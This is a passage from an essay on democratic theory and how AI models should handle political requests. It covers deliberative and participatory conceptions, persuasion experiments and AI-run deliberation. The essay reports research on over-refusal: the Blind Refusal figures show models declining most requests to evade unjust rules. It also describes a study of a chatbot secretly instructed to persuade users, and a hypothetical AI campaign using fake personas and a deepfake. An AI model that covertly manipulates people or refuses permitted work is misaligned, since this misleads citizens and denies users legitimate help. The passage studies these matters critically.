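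A harder case is an order to remove opposition supporters from the voter register, issued under a law the governing majority has just passed. The majoritarian has no reason to protect this law, since it takes away the equal votes that give a majority its authority. The model should help officials refuse. If refusing openly would only get them replaced by more obedient staff, there is even a case for helping them delay. But the diesel officials might also say they are saving democracy, so the model should ask to see the order and not rely on their description of the government.

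Presuming that officials who resist are a healthy check on power can also favor the wrong side. After Hungary's voters removed Orbán in April 2026, officials appointed under him could have cited their independence as a reason to obstruct the new government. A model that helped them by default would have helped the losing side keep some of the power voters had just taken away.

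## The deliberative conception: protect public reasoning

Waldron cites the 1966 abortion debate to show that legislatures can reason well about rights, but on his account the equal vote gives the losing side a reason to accept the law. On the deliberative conception, much of that reason comes from the debate itself. A governing majority might publish the court bill at midnight and pass it at three in the morning, while ministers falsely claim that the judges take foreign money. Even if the vote count were the same as it would have been after six months of honest argument, a deliberative theorist would say that the law lacks the authority such argument would have given it.

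### Reasons that other citizens could accept

The deliberative conception owes most to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He contrasts strategic action, in which a speaker uses threats, rewards or tricks to get a result, with communicative action, in which the speaker offers reasons and accepts that the listener may reject them or answer with better ones. For Habermas, a law is legitimate only if the people it affects could agree to it through communicative action, in a discussion where anyone could speak, nobody faced threats, and participants meant what they said. He knew that no real discussion meets these conditions, but they are a standard for criticizing real ones, much as the idea of a fair trial is a standard for criticizing courts.

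In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas adapted this ideal to large states. Citizens notice problems and work out arguments in an informal public sphere of conversations, newspapers, associations and protests. Officials in a formal sphere of parliaments and courts turn some of those arguments into binding decisions.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen described an ideal procedure in a 1989 essay, *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*. Participants give reasons for their proposals, wealth and power give nobody an extra say, and everyone looks for reasons that could persuade all the others. If they find none, they vote. Cohen expects people to vote differently once they have had to look for reasons that others could accept, because merely wanting something is not such a reason.

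In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson start from disputes that discussion doesn't resolve, such as abortion. Rawls asked officials to give public reasons on constitutional essentials, and Gutmann and Thompson ask for something similar in ordinary politics. They think citizens should openly offer reasons that others who also want fair terms could accept, and rely on evidence that others can examine. A minister who says the court has delayed housing projects by four years gives a public reason, because opponents can check the figure and dispute its importance, but a minister who cites a private revelation gives them nothing to check. People who still disagree should respect one another's positions and keep the decision open to revision.

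A vote count records what people prefer but not how they came to prefer it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, similarly criticize opinion polls for collecting "raw" opinions that respondents have never had to justify to anyone. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to address this problem. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, let them study the issue and discuss it in small groups, and survey them again. Schumpeter considered voters' confusion a permanent fact about politics, whereas Fishkin's method is based on the view that it results partly from poor conditions for thinking. But as Revel and Pénigaud point out, the second survey shows what the public would think if it had deliberated, not what it actually thinks.

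### Honest argument and invented crowds

A model built on the deliberative conception would refuse to manipulate people or fake mass opinion. For example, a lobbying firm might ask for 5,000 comments on the court bill, each in the voice of a different invented citizen. Even if every argument were sound, officials would read the comments as evidence of what 5,000 people think. The model should refuse, but it could help 5,000 real people put their own views into words, or write one long submission under the firm's name.

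The model would promote accuracy, opposing arguments and reason-giving without being asked. If a legislator wanted a speech in favor of the court bill, the model would write a one-sided one, correct a false statistic in the notes, and tell the legislator which objection the opposition is likely to raise. It wouldn't force the objection into the speech, because advocacy is part of public reasoning as long as other people can answer it.

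An AI following the deliberative conception would treat as contested whatever reasonable citizens still dispute after honest argument, including abortion, tax rates and the powers of courts. It would draft the court bill for open debate, but would not help ministers hide the same clause deep in a fisheries bill.

All this depends on telling manipulation from persuasion. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, rejects two simple ways of doing so. He argues that accuracy is not enough, because people can be deceived using only true facts. He also argues that developers should not train a model never to change anyone's mind, because this would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever a user was about to change their mind for a good reason. People may properly yield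 to what Habermas, whom Stray quotes, called "the unforced force of the better argument".

### Maximum equal approval

Stray's own proposal, which he calls maximum equal approval, is a target developers can measure. On a controversial question, a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would call fair to their view, with equal approval from both sides.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the idea precise and tested it. They compare answers by the approval each gets from the two sides, *s*₁ and *s*₂. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more and the other no less. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they then choose the one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

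In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers to 200 questions on 20 issues, most of them adapted from posts on the website Reddit. Approval runs from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for five kinds of answer:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
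| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

If these are the scores for a single question, Grok's default is eliminated because both sides prefer the balanced answer, even though its gap is tiny. GPT's default remains because liberals prefer it to the balanced answer, and each one-sided answer remains because its own side likes it best. Of the four remaining answers, the balanced one has the smallest gap and wins. The example shows why the target needs both parts, since a refusal that annoyed everybody equally would satisfy a target of equality alone.

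The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the tradeoffs. They came closest to the target on 60 percent of the issues, far more often than any other kind of answer. On average, people's approval was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer written for their own side. The drop was larger on abortion, at 0.26 among conservatives. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

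That participant had a point about the method, whatever one thinks of vouchers. Deliberative theorists object that counting votes ignores people's reasons, and maximum equal approval counts approvals in the same way. Two paragraphs can win approval from both sides and still mislead them. Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values rather than facts. They suggest that having to satisfy opponents will also encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this.

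Rules requiring balance can also backfire. From 1949 the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* notes a common belief that many stations responded by avoiding controversy. Critics of neutrality also say that it can give fringe views equal time. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can only approximate neutrality and should not always want it.

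Maximum equal approval therefore seems most useful for value questions, after a separate check of the facts. It is a poor guide to answering "Is this country a democracy?" when the government has jailed the opposition leader. The answer should mention the jailing even if the government's supporters may dislike any answer that does.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to build a deliberative AI system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by a ranked-choice count of the predicted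 rankings. The members then rank several of these statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the system writes revised versions.

In 75 groups of six, one person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. That lead is modest, but the machine also works in seconds. Members' views moved closer together after they used the machine, but not when people only exchanged opinions.

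The machine's effect on minorities is harder to judge. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. But Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that participants' positions tended to shift toward the majority. A minority could gain space in the text while losing supporters in the group. Participants may have been moved by better arguments or by ordinary social pressure, and the shift alone isn't enough to tell which.

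The 2024 system uses models that are now very old. More recent work spares people even more effort, and *Habermolt* (2026) delegates the deliberation itself to AI representatives. The public may not welcome this. Sharoff describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, though they did not see what such a system would produce.

The Habermas Machine complicates any rule against manipulation because it selects wording that it predicts people will endorse, as a manipulative campaign would. Unlike the targets of such a campaign, participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, saw the same text as everyone else in their group, and could criticize it before the final choice. A rule should therefore target concealment and the lack of a chance to reply, not the attempt to win approval.

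Endorsement still proves less than it seems to. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that popular AI-written statements may be "vague enough to obscure disagreement". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. If Volpe is right, the Habermas Machine fits Cohen's theory better than Habermas's.

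### What the persuasion experiments imply

The Habermas Machine takes no side, but other researchers have tested AI systems that do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

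The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight paid hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Using the AI that had beaten the debaters to coach them did not clearly help. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised 21.3.

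Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage mainly to volume. Debaters wrote 54 words per message, compared with 294 for AI. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. Accuracy hardly seemed to matter, since people who heard a larger share of false claims were almost no more likely to think their partner had made things up.

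These results make it hard to define manipulation by its effect. AI won mostly by offering more information, which is close to what a deliberative theorist wants from a speaker. A rule that penalized models for changing minds would penalize informative answers too. This is a problem for the EU code's clause on "harmful manipulation", which lists persuasion alongside deception. But since listeners can't screen out false claims, the model and its developer have to be responsible for accuracy. AI also made an average of 37 claims per conversation, more than most people can examine. A model that argues a political case should probably make fewer claims, give its sources and invite objections, even if this makes it less persuasive.

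The effects had also faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

People in these experiments knew they were having an argument. To study hidden persuasion in everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

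The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the hidden campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. Part of the gap probably reflects timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. But the hidden campaign also had little chance to work, because 40 percent of its targets never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

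A rule against covert persuasion is still necessary. Velez and colleagues note that even a small effect could decide a close election. More fundamentally, the deliberative objection doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A user who doesn't know that the chatbot is arguing can't ask who gave it the instruction or look for opposing arguments. A law that requires proof of significant harm, like the EU's ban on manipulative techniques, would probably not cover this chatbot. A ban on undisclosed political instructions would, and auditors could enforce it by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking its answers for new political content.

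### True messages, each chosen for its reader

The test request for thousands of individually tailored campaign messages is harder, because they can be written without any falsehood. In a referendum on the court bill, the campaign against the court might ask a model to write to each of the 40,000 voters it has on file, using whichever true fact is most likely to move that person. Landlords would read that the court upheld a rent cap, and tenants that it struck down a limit on evictions. A woman whose brother was murdered would read about a killer who went free after one of the court's rulings.

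Each message is accurate, and each reader concludes that the court is against people like them. Someone who saw all the messages would see that the court sometimes rules for landlords and sometimes for tenants, as one would expect of an impartial court. The campaign depends on nobody doing so. Opponents can't answer an argument they never hear, and neighbors who discuss the messages will find that they have been debating different things.

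The campaign could fairly reply that canvassers tailor their messages too. Tenants have a good reason to care about evictions, and a message about farm subsidies would waste their time. A deliberative model therefore shouldn't object to all tailoring. Telling people how a policy affects them gives them a reason they can weigh, whereas picking a fact because a grieving reader is unlikely to consider anything else does not. A useful test is whether the message would still work if it began by explaining why the campaign had chosen it for this reader. "You rent your home, so here is how the court has ruled on renting" would pass this test, but "Your brother was murdered, so we expect this case to upset you" would not.

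The tenants' message passes that test but leaves out the rent cap, so a second requirement is necessary, that the selection of facts should not give a false picture. The model should decline the request as the campaign put it and offer to write one message for tenants and another for landlords, each mentioning both housing rulings, with every version posted on a public page. The campaign could still argue that the court has too much power. This approach is more permissive than OpenAI's rule on targeted persuasion and much stricter than the minimalist conception.

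Velez and colleagues say that existing research finds only modest effects from tailoring messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims explained most of AI's advantage, though supporters of a ban often assume that tailored messages are unusually powerful. A better objection to the 40,000 messages, which would hold even if the campaign lost, is that they replace a public argument with 40,000 private ones.

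Refusal could also hurt small charities and activists. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help these groups compete with richer rivals, and they are the least able to afford other ways of reaching voters. The rule is also easy to evade, because a campaign can request messages one at a time, and no single request would look suspicious.

### Conflict that argument does not remove

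Everything so far assumes that politics goes better when people exchange reasons calmly. Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, thinks this is a mistaken view of politics. In Mouffe's view, nobody can eliminate antagonism, and any consensus leaves someone out. Calling the consensus rational makes that exclusion harder to challenge. Mouffe thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight to win but accept each other's right to fight. Mouffe calls this agonistic pluralism, and it gives passion a proper place in politics.

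Mouffe's objection has some force against the way chatbots write. If a nurse on strike asks for an angry leaflet and gets two measured paragraphs on the hospital's budget, the model has helped the side that benefits from calm. A deliberative theorist can reply that public reasoning is a property of the whole debate, so not every leaflet has to be balanced. The model should write the angry leaflet, get the pay figures right, and do the same for the hospital. Her objection is a good reason not to impose balance on people who want to advocate. It is a much weaker reason to permit fake supporters or hidden persuasion, since adversaries who respect each other also need to know who their opponents are.

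Deliberative experiments also tend to gather strangers for an hour and focus on their individual opinions, although most political power belongs to organized groups with shared interests. ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centers and child-care providers, faced a crisis in 2022 when the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members and some rural members supported the decision. A statement of common ground on abortion would have been empty or false. The coalition survived because its leaders had negotiated with one another for years and still needed each other. In 2023, it helped win a large package of social legislation.

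Habermas allows for bargaining if the terms are fair to all parties, so the example doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that a model shouldn't steer every conflict toward agreement. If a tenants' union asks how to get more from a landlord, the model should help it bargain rather than treat its self-interest as a failure of reasoning.

Lazar and Manuali, who have similar worries, observe that AI deliberation projects put participants in a "privileged, jury-like position", discussing matters that mostly don't affect them, and that almost any method would look good under those conditions. When interests clash, they argue, the losers need a procedure they can understand, inspect and challenge. Majority voting with protection for basic rights and persistent minorities meets this requirement, but a language model's synthesis does not, because nobody can show the losers how their views led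 to the result. Revel and Pénigaud similarly want such syntheses to guide public debate but never to be binding decisions.

So Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere, to translate and simplify official documents, moderate discussions, or help people find reliable information. They admit the line between the two spheres isn't sharp. Suppose parliament invites comments on the court bill and receives 30,000. A model that summarizes them for legislators isn't deciding anything, but most legislators will read only the summary. Lazar and Manuali warn that models tend to reproduce the most common points and miss rare but important ones, such as a warning from the few people a proposal would seriously harm. Parliament should at least publish the comments, so that anyone whose warning is missing from the summary can prove it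 before the vote.

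## The participatory conception: help citizens act for themselves

On the participatory conception, citizens should make some decisions themselves, in national politics and also where they live and work. If parliament published all 30,000 comments on the court bill and every legislator read them, the people who wrote them still wouldn't have decided anything. On this view, that is a shortcoming even if the discussion is excellent.

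### Learning by taking part

In the 1960s, most political theorists wanted ordinary citizens to do little beyond voting. Surveys had found widespread indifference to politics and a good deal of authoritarian opinion, so theorists influenced by Schumpeter worried that wider participation would make democracies unstable. In *Participation and Recent Theories of Democracy*, Pateman (1970) replied that institutions were producing the apathy these theorists had taken as fixed. Most employees carry out decisions they had no part in making. They get no practice in governing and little reason to think they could do it, so it is sensible for them to stay out of politics.

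Pateman drew on Rousseau, John Stuart Mill and the English socialist G. D. H. Cole to argue that people learn to participate by participating. A warehouse worker who helps set the shift schedule learns that speaking up can change things. She picks up skills such as running a meeting, and she has to think about what her colleagues need. She is then better prepared to take part in town or national politics. Because people get better at participating the more they do it, a participatory system should sustain itself.

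Some practices that look like participation don't have this effect. Pateman calls it pseudo participation when the manager has already chosen the schedule and holds a meeting to get the staff to accept it. Participation is partial if the staff can influence the manager but the manager decides, and full if everyone in the deciding group has equal power over the outcome. An AI model asked to run a "staff consultation" on a schedule the manager has already chosen should decline to present the question as open, though it could help the manager explain the decision honestly.

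The evidence that participation at work educates citizens is mixed. Pateman conceded that most workers in Yugoslavia showed little interest in the councils through which they could help run their firms. Adman (2008), in *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, followed a representative sample of Swedes over time and found no effect of workplace participation on political participation. Earlier studies that questioned people only once may have overestimated the effect, since people who are already politically active may speak up more at work. *High Involvement Work Systems and Political Efficacy* reports that when one employer gave its workers more say, their confidence in their political influence rose in a department where the change went well and fell in another where managers gave little support and labor relations were bad. A review, *Spillover effect of workplace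 democracy* (2022), describes the findings as inconsistent.

Pateman had a second argument that doesn't depend on these results. Dahl, one of the theorists she criticized, defined a political system broadly enough to include private clubs. By that definition a firm is a political system too, and helping to run it is political participation, whether or not it leads anyone to vote. She still held this view in a 2018 conversation, published as *Reflecting on Fifty Years of Democratic Theory* (Pateman and Smith 2019), where she called employment "a vast undemocratic area of life within democracies".

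### Strong democracy and open democracy

In *Strong Democracy* (1984), Benjamin Barber criticized "thin" democracy, in which citizens are mostly private individuals who choose and watch their leaders. He wanted all citizens to govern themselves in at least some public matters, though he didn't expect them to govern all the time. He proposed neighborhood assemblies, national service, and a national initiative and referendum process. Citizens would vote on each initiative twice, some months apart, to have time to reconsider.

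In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore objects to elections themselves because they tend to favor people who are prominent, well connected or confident. She would give large assemblies of citizens chosen by lot a central role in lawmaking, and let other citizens propose laws and call referendums. One of her main examples is Iceland, where a council of 25 people who weren't professional politicians drafted a constitution in 2011 and invited comments online. In a 2012 referendum, about two-thirds of voters supported using the draft as a basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it.

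Landemore could equally well be grouped with the deliberative theorists. She expects assemblies to make good laws because diverse groups reason well together, and she considers deliberation essential to legitimacy. Her theory is participatory because ordinary citizens would write the laws, not just advise lawmakers. But an assembly of 150 people leaves out millions of others, and an equal chance of selection gives them little of the practice that Pateman values.

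Pateman thinks good deliberation is necessary but not sufficient. In Pateman and Smith, she says that people can have excellent discussions without changing who holds power over them. A company could use the Habermas Machine to find a statement on working hours that all its employees endorse, and its directors could then ignore it.

### What the model would do

A model built on the participatory conception would promote organizing, petitions, ballot initiatives and self-government at work and in local communities. If a user asked for another way to get to work because the city was cutting her bus route, the model would suggest one and might add that the transit agency was holding a public hearing on Thursday. One sentence about the hearing is probably enough, because a user who is lectured on citizenship when she asks for directions may stop asking. OpenAI's red line on civic participation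 doesn't require models to promote participation in this way.

The model would refuse to help exclude people from participation. It wouldn't help an official schedule the hearing for a time when the route's passengers are at work, or help an employer identify likely union organizers in order to fire them. It would help an official limit speakers to three minutes each, because that rule lets more people speak.

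The model would treat the question of which decisions experts or representatives should keep as contested. Even people who want much more self-government may not want a referendum on a vaccine's dose, and they may disagree about whether to hold one on interest rates or the design of a bridge. If a government asked for the court bill, the model would draft it and suggest putting the question to a citizens' assembly or a public vote, but it wouldn't insist.

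A more ambitious proposal would change how models represent people. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, want developers to ground alignment in everyday civic life. They draw on John Dewey's account of publics forming around shared problems, Harry Boyte's writing on the politics of everyday work, and Danielle Allen's study of trust between citizens. They think a model needs to represent a person's role, responsibilities, relationships and purpose. For example, a student, a teacher and the principal might all ask a model for advice after a fight at school. A model that ignores their roles may treat the school's disciplinary policy as optional for all three.

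Ceresa and Ceresa tested three older open models by comparing their internal activity when they responded as, for example, a "communal" person and an "independent" one. They then measured where the models fell between the two in ordinary situations that used neither word. Llama 2 scored −0.047 on a scale from independent (0) to communal (1), and 0.707 on a similar scale from dishonest to honest. The newer Llama 3 scored higher on honesty, at 0.905, but was no more communal.

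This comparison is weaker than it looks. Developers train models to avoid dishonesty because it is a fault, whereas an independent person can be an excellent citizen and may be the first to object at a meeting. The study also measured internal representations, not what the models would tell a student or teacher.

The proposal is still useful because it encourages a model to notice when a private problem is shared. If a tenant complains about a broken boiler, the model could ask whether the neighbors have the same problem before writing a letter from the tenant alone. But people can also learn from their roles to accept their place. Most firms define a warehouse worker's role as following instructions, and Pateman would want the model to help workers change that role as well as perform it.

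### An unlawful sit-in

Suppose a city council plans to close a branch library. It held its only hearing on a weekday morning, when most of the library's users were at work. Thirty residents want to stay in the reading room after closing time until the council agrees to an evening hearing. They ask a model for a plan, a press statement, advice on staying peaceful and an explanation of the charges they might face.

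The strongest reason to refuse is that the law against trespass is reasonable. The residents don't claim otherwise, and they are breaking it to protest about something else. Thirty determined people may also not represent the city, and the council won an election. But the residents are asking the council to let more people take part in the decision, not trying to make it themselves, and they are protesting in public, where other citizens can judge them.

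A participatory model should therefore help if the protest is open and nonviolent, the participants accept the legal risk, and nobody else loses the chance to take part. It would write the statement, assign someone to keep the exits clear, explain the likely charges, and mention that a petition or a lawful rally might also work. It would refuse to help chain a fire door or disable an alarm. It would also refuse to plan a sit-in at a polling station or at a hearing where opponents are due to speak, because that would stop other people from participating.

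The model can't confirm that the hearing took place when the residents say it did. This matters less than it would if they wanted to act in secret, since the council and the newspapers can correct a false story. The model also doesn't have to agree with the cause. It should give the same help to residents who hold a sit-in at city hall to demand a hearing on a planned refugee shelter, but it shouldn't help them block the shelter's door.

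Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, argues more broadly that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt harmful developments, because disruption forces other people to confront injustices they would rather ignore. He describes Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who helped organize a blockade of OpenAI's entrance and refused to leave when the police arrived. According to Holdo, she is the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI.

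Holdo makes the value of protest sound more settled than it is by saying that scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed that protest is indispensable. Pateman was writing against theorists who thought widespread participation could be dangerous, and people who value protest still disagree about unlawful protest. Holdo also does not explain how to tell a justified disruption from an unjustified one, and a model would need a way to do so.

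A blockade is harder to defend than the library sit-in because it stops other people from getting to work. A cautious model could write the public statement and explain the legal risks but leave out the plan for blocking the door, particularly if it can't tell whether an ambulance could get through. ChatGPT should give the same answer about blocking OpenAI's door as it would about any other company's.

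### What *Blind Refusal* measured

Current models may be reluctant to help with any of this. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar 2026) tested how models respond when users want to break rules that don't deserve obedience. It covered four reasons a rule might not deserve it: the authority has no right to make the rule, its content is unjust or absurd, officials apply it unfairly, or the user has a compelling reason for an exception. The study combined these reasons with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and added a control group of rules that people ought to follow.

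An AI model wrote the requests. In one, an emergency-room doctor wants to treat patients without triggering a system that reports their immigration status to the authorities. Automated checks removed cases in which a politically moderate person wouldn't see the injustice immediately, as well as requests for forged documents, which a model would have a separate reason to refuse. The researchers gave the remaining 1,290 cases to 18 model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without extra reasoning.

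GPT-5.4 judged the answers with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. An answer counted as help only if the user could then do what they had asked for help with. An answer that offered sympathy and suggested a lawyer counted as a refusal. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these judgments and agreed with nearly all.

The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to evade bad rules. Many of those requests called for knowledge that could do harm elsewhere, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still refused 59.6 percent of the rest. In more than half of all the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined anyway. The results varied greatly between models, as these four show:

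| Model | Helped evade bad rules | Helped evade just rules |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 9.7% | 0.0% |

"Blind" is a little too strong, since the models helped with 24.6 percent of requests about bad rules, compared with 4.2 percent of requests about just rules. Grok 4 was the most helpful mainly because it was the most permissive. Newer models released since then may behave differently.

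The study fits the participatory conception in one respect, because it covers bosses, schools and housing associations as well as governments. But it provides little evidence of whether models support participation. Pattison and colleagues excluded requests for help with a complaint or a legal challenge, so a model that refused to help the doctor evade the system might still have helped her organize her colleagues against it. Most of the users in the published examples want to get around a rule in secret, whereas a sit-in works only if people see it. The study includes civil disobedience and collective action, such as a warehouse walkout, among its categories, but reports no separate results for either.

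Some of the refusals would also be right under another conception of democracy. Elected governments made several of the rules, and a majoritarian might want a model to respect those until voters or legislators change them. The researchers' categories are inconsistent on this point. They say that an elected government that passes a bad law is not an illegitimate authority, but their examples of illegitimate authority include an elected government that censors journalists. The five conceptions disagree about whether censorship makes such a government illegitimate or only makes its law unjust.

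### Cheaper participation, or a substitute for it

AI can do much of the work that keeps people out of politics. A ballot initiative needs a legally sound text, thousands of signatures and a campaign, which used to require lawyers, money and months of volunteer work. With a good AI model, a tenants' group could draft a law in days. Someone who believes in participation should welcome this, especially since people with money and education have long found it easier to take part.

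The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, fears that AI could also destroy the value of initiatives, which he regards as "safety valves" that let citizens act when their representatives ignore them. In his hypothetical scenario for 2029, an AI system with hidden funders finds public anxiety about immigration in a European country. It drafts an initiative for mass deportations, directs volunteers to likely signers and gets the measure onto the ballot within weeks. Fake personas posing as neighbors and retired soldiers argue for it online, a fake recording makes a political leader appear to support it, and it passes with 58 percent of the vote.

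Much of what is wrong in this story comes from the fake neighbors and the fake recording, which a deliberative model would already refuse to produce. It is harder to say what would be wrong if every message were honest. The signatures and votes would still come from real people, but nobody in the country would have had to start the initiative, persuade a skeptical friend or compromise over the wording to keep an ally. Gathering signatures is tedious, but it is how campaigners meet one another and discover objections. Altman worries about this loss too, and expects AI to weaken civil society as it makes initiatives cheaper and more frequent.

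He proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, independent audits and AI platforms run in the public interest. These would help expose fakes, but they wouldn't slow an honest campaign that moves too fast for anyone to think about it. Barber's two votes, held some months apart, would do more to slow such a campaign. A participatory model could contribute by leaving the main choices to the campaigners. Before drafting the tenants' initiative, it would ask them what they want the initiative to achieve and which compromises they would accept. It would help volunteers plan their rounds and practice answering objections, but it wouldn't pose as a volunteer.

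Making initiatives easier to produce creates another problem, because voters have to read them all. A voter with 60 measures on the ballot might be glad to let software decide. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies "digital twins", AI agents that each represent one citizen's political preferences. In one experiment, 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from the programs of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

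The best model was right about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 77 percent accuracy, a twin choosing between 40 pairs of policies would get about nine wrong. The models were also less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. Less educated citizens already tend to participate less, so twins would be worst at representing some of the people who most need it. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But the models weren't really twins of individuals, since two people with the same details would get the same prediction.

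The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The answers of only 5 percent of participants explained about 30 percent of the variation in the policies' popularity. Adding predicted answers for some of the others raised this to about 75 percent. A city could use such a method to identify which proposals deserve a public meeting, which is much less worrying than using it to pass the proposals.

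On Pateman's view, even a perfectly accurate twin would be a poor substitute for participation. It would record what a citizen thinks now, but Pateman expects people's views and abilities to change when they take part. The citizen would get the decisions she wanted but miss what she would have learned by making them herself. A defender of twins could reply that representatives already decide for us, and that a nurse who works nights may otherwise have no say at all. But representatives have to defend their decisions in public, and voters can remove those who decide badly, whereas the nurse may not even notice which votes her twin got wrong.

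A model can save the nurse time without casting her vote for her. It could sort the 60 measures by how much they affect her, summarize the arguments on the few she cares about, and point out where her stated views conflict. She can skip the rest, as voters do now. The model could also tell her that her hospital's staff council has an empty seat.

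## Where the five conceptions give different instructions

Each conception's answers can look obvious until they are compared with the others'. The table shows how five models, one built on each conception, answer the eight test requests in the versions discussed so far. A model that treats a request for a draft or a plan as contested still does the work, but includes the objections.

| Request | Minimalist electoral | Liberal-constitutional | Majoritarian | Deliberative | Participatory |
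|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False polling date | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2. Postponing an election the government expects to lose | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3. Press licenses that a minister can deny at will | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4. Officials' secret plan to stall a new law | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5. Individually tailored campaign messages, all true | Help | Help | Help | Refuse | Help |
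| 6. Unlawful sit-in at the library | Contested | Refuse | Refuse | Contested | Help |
| 7. Bill ending the court's power to strike down laws | Contested | Refuse | Help | Contested | Help |
| 8. "Is this country a democracy?" | Help | Help | Help | Contested | Help |

The top four rows are uniform partly because they describe bad cases. If the officials in row 4 were stalling a law that closed a religious sect's places of worship, the liberal-constitutional model would help them refuse to enforce it, but the majoritarian model might only help them take their objections to parliament.

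The conceptions disagree more than row 8 shows, because "help" there only means giving a direct answer, whatever that answer is. Suppose a country has fair elections but its parliament has just closed the constitutional court. Under the minimalist and majoritarian models, the country would be a democracy. Under the liberal-constitutional model, it would be less of a democracy than it was last year. Under the participatory model, it would be only partly a democracy, as almost any country would be.

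Rows 5, 6 and 7 contain the real disagreements about what a model should do: whether it is wrong to persuade people with true but one-sided claims, whether breaking the law can be democratic, and whether a lawful majority may remove the limits on its own power. The last question has the most at stake and has recently caused political conflict in both Mexico and Israel.

### Mexico's elected judges

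In 2023 and early 2024, Mexico's Supreme Court annulled several of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's measures, including changes to the electricity law. In February 2024 he proposed that voters elect every judge in the country. No country had ever elected all its judges, according to the preliminary report of the Organization of American States' election observers (OEA 2025).

The proposal stalled because López Obrador's party, Morena, lacked the two-thirds majority in Congress needed to amend the constitution. Claudia Sheinbaum then included it in her platform for the June 2024 presidential election, which she won easily. The new Congress took office on September 1 and passed the amendment by September 11, and more than half of the state legislatures ratified it within a day.

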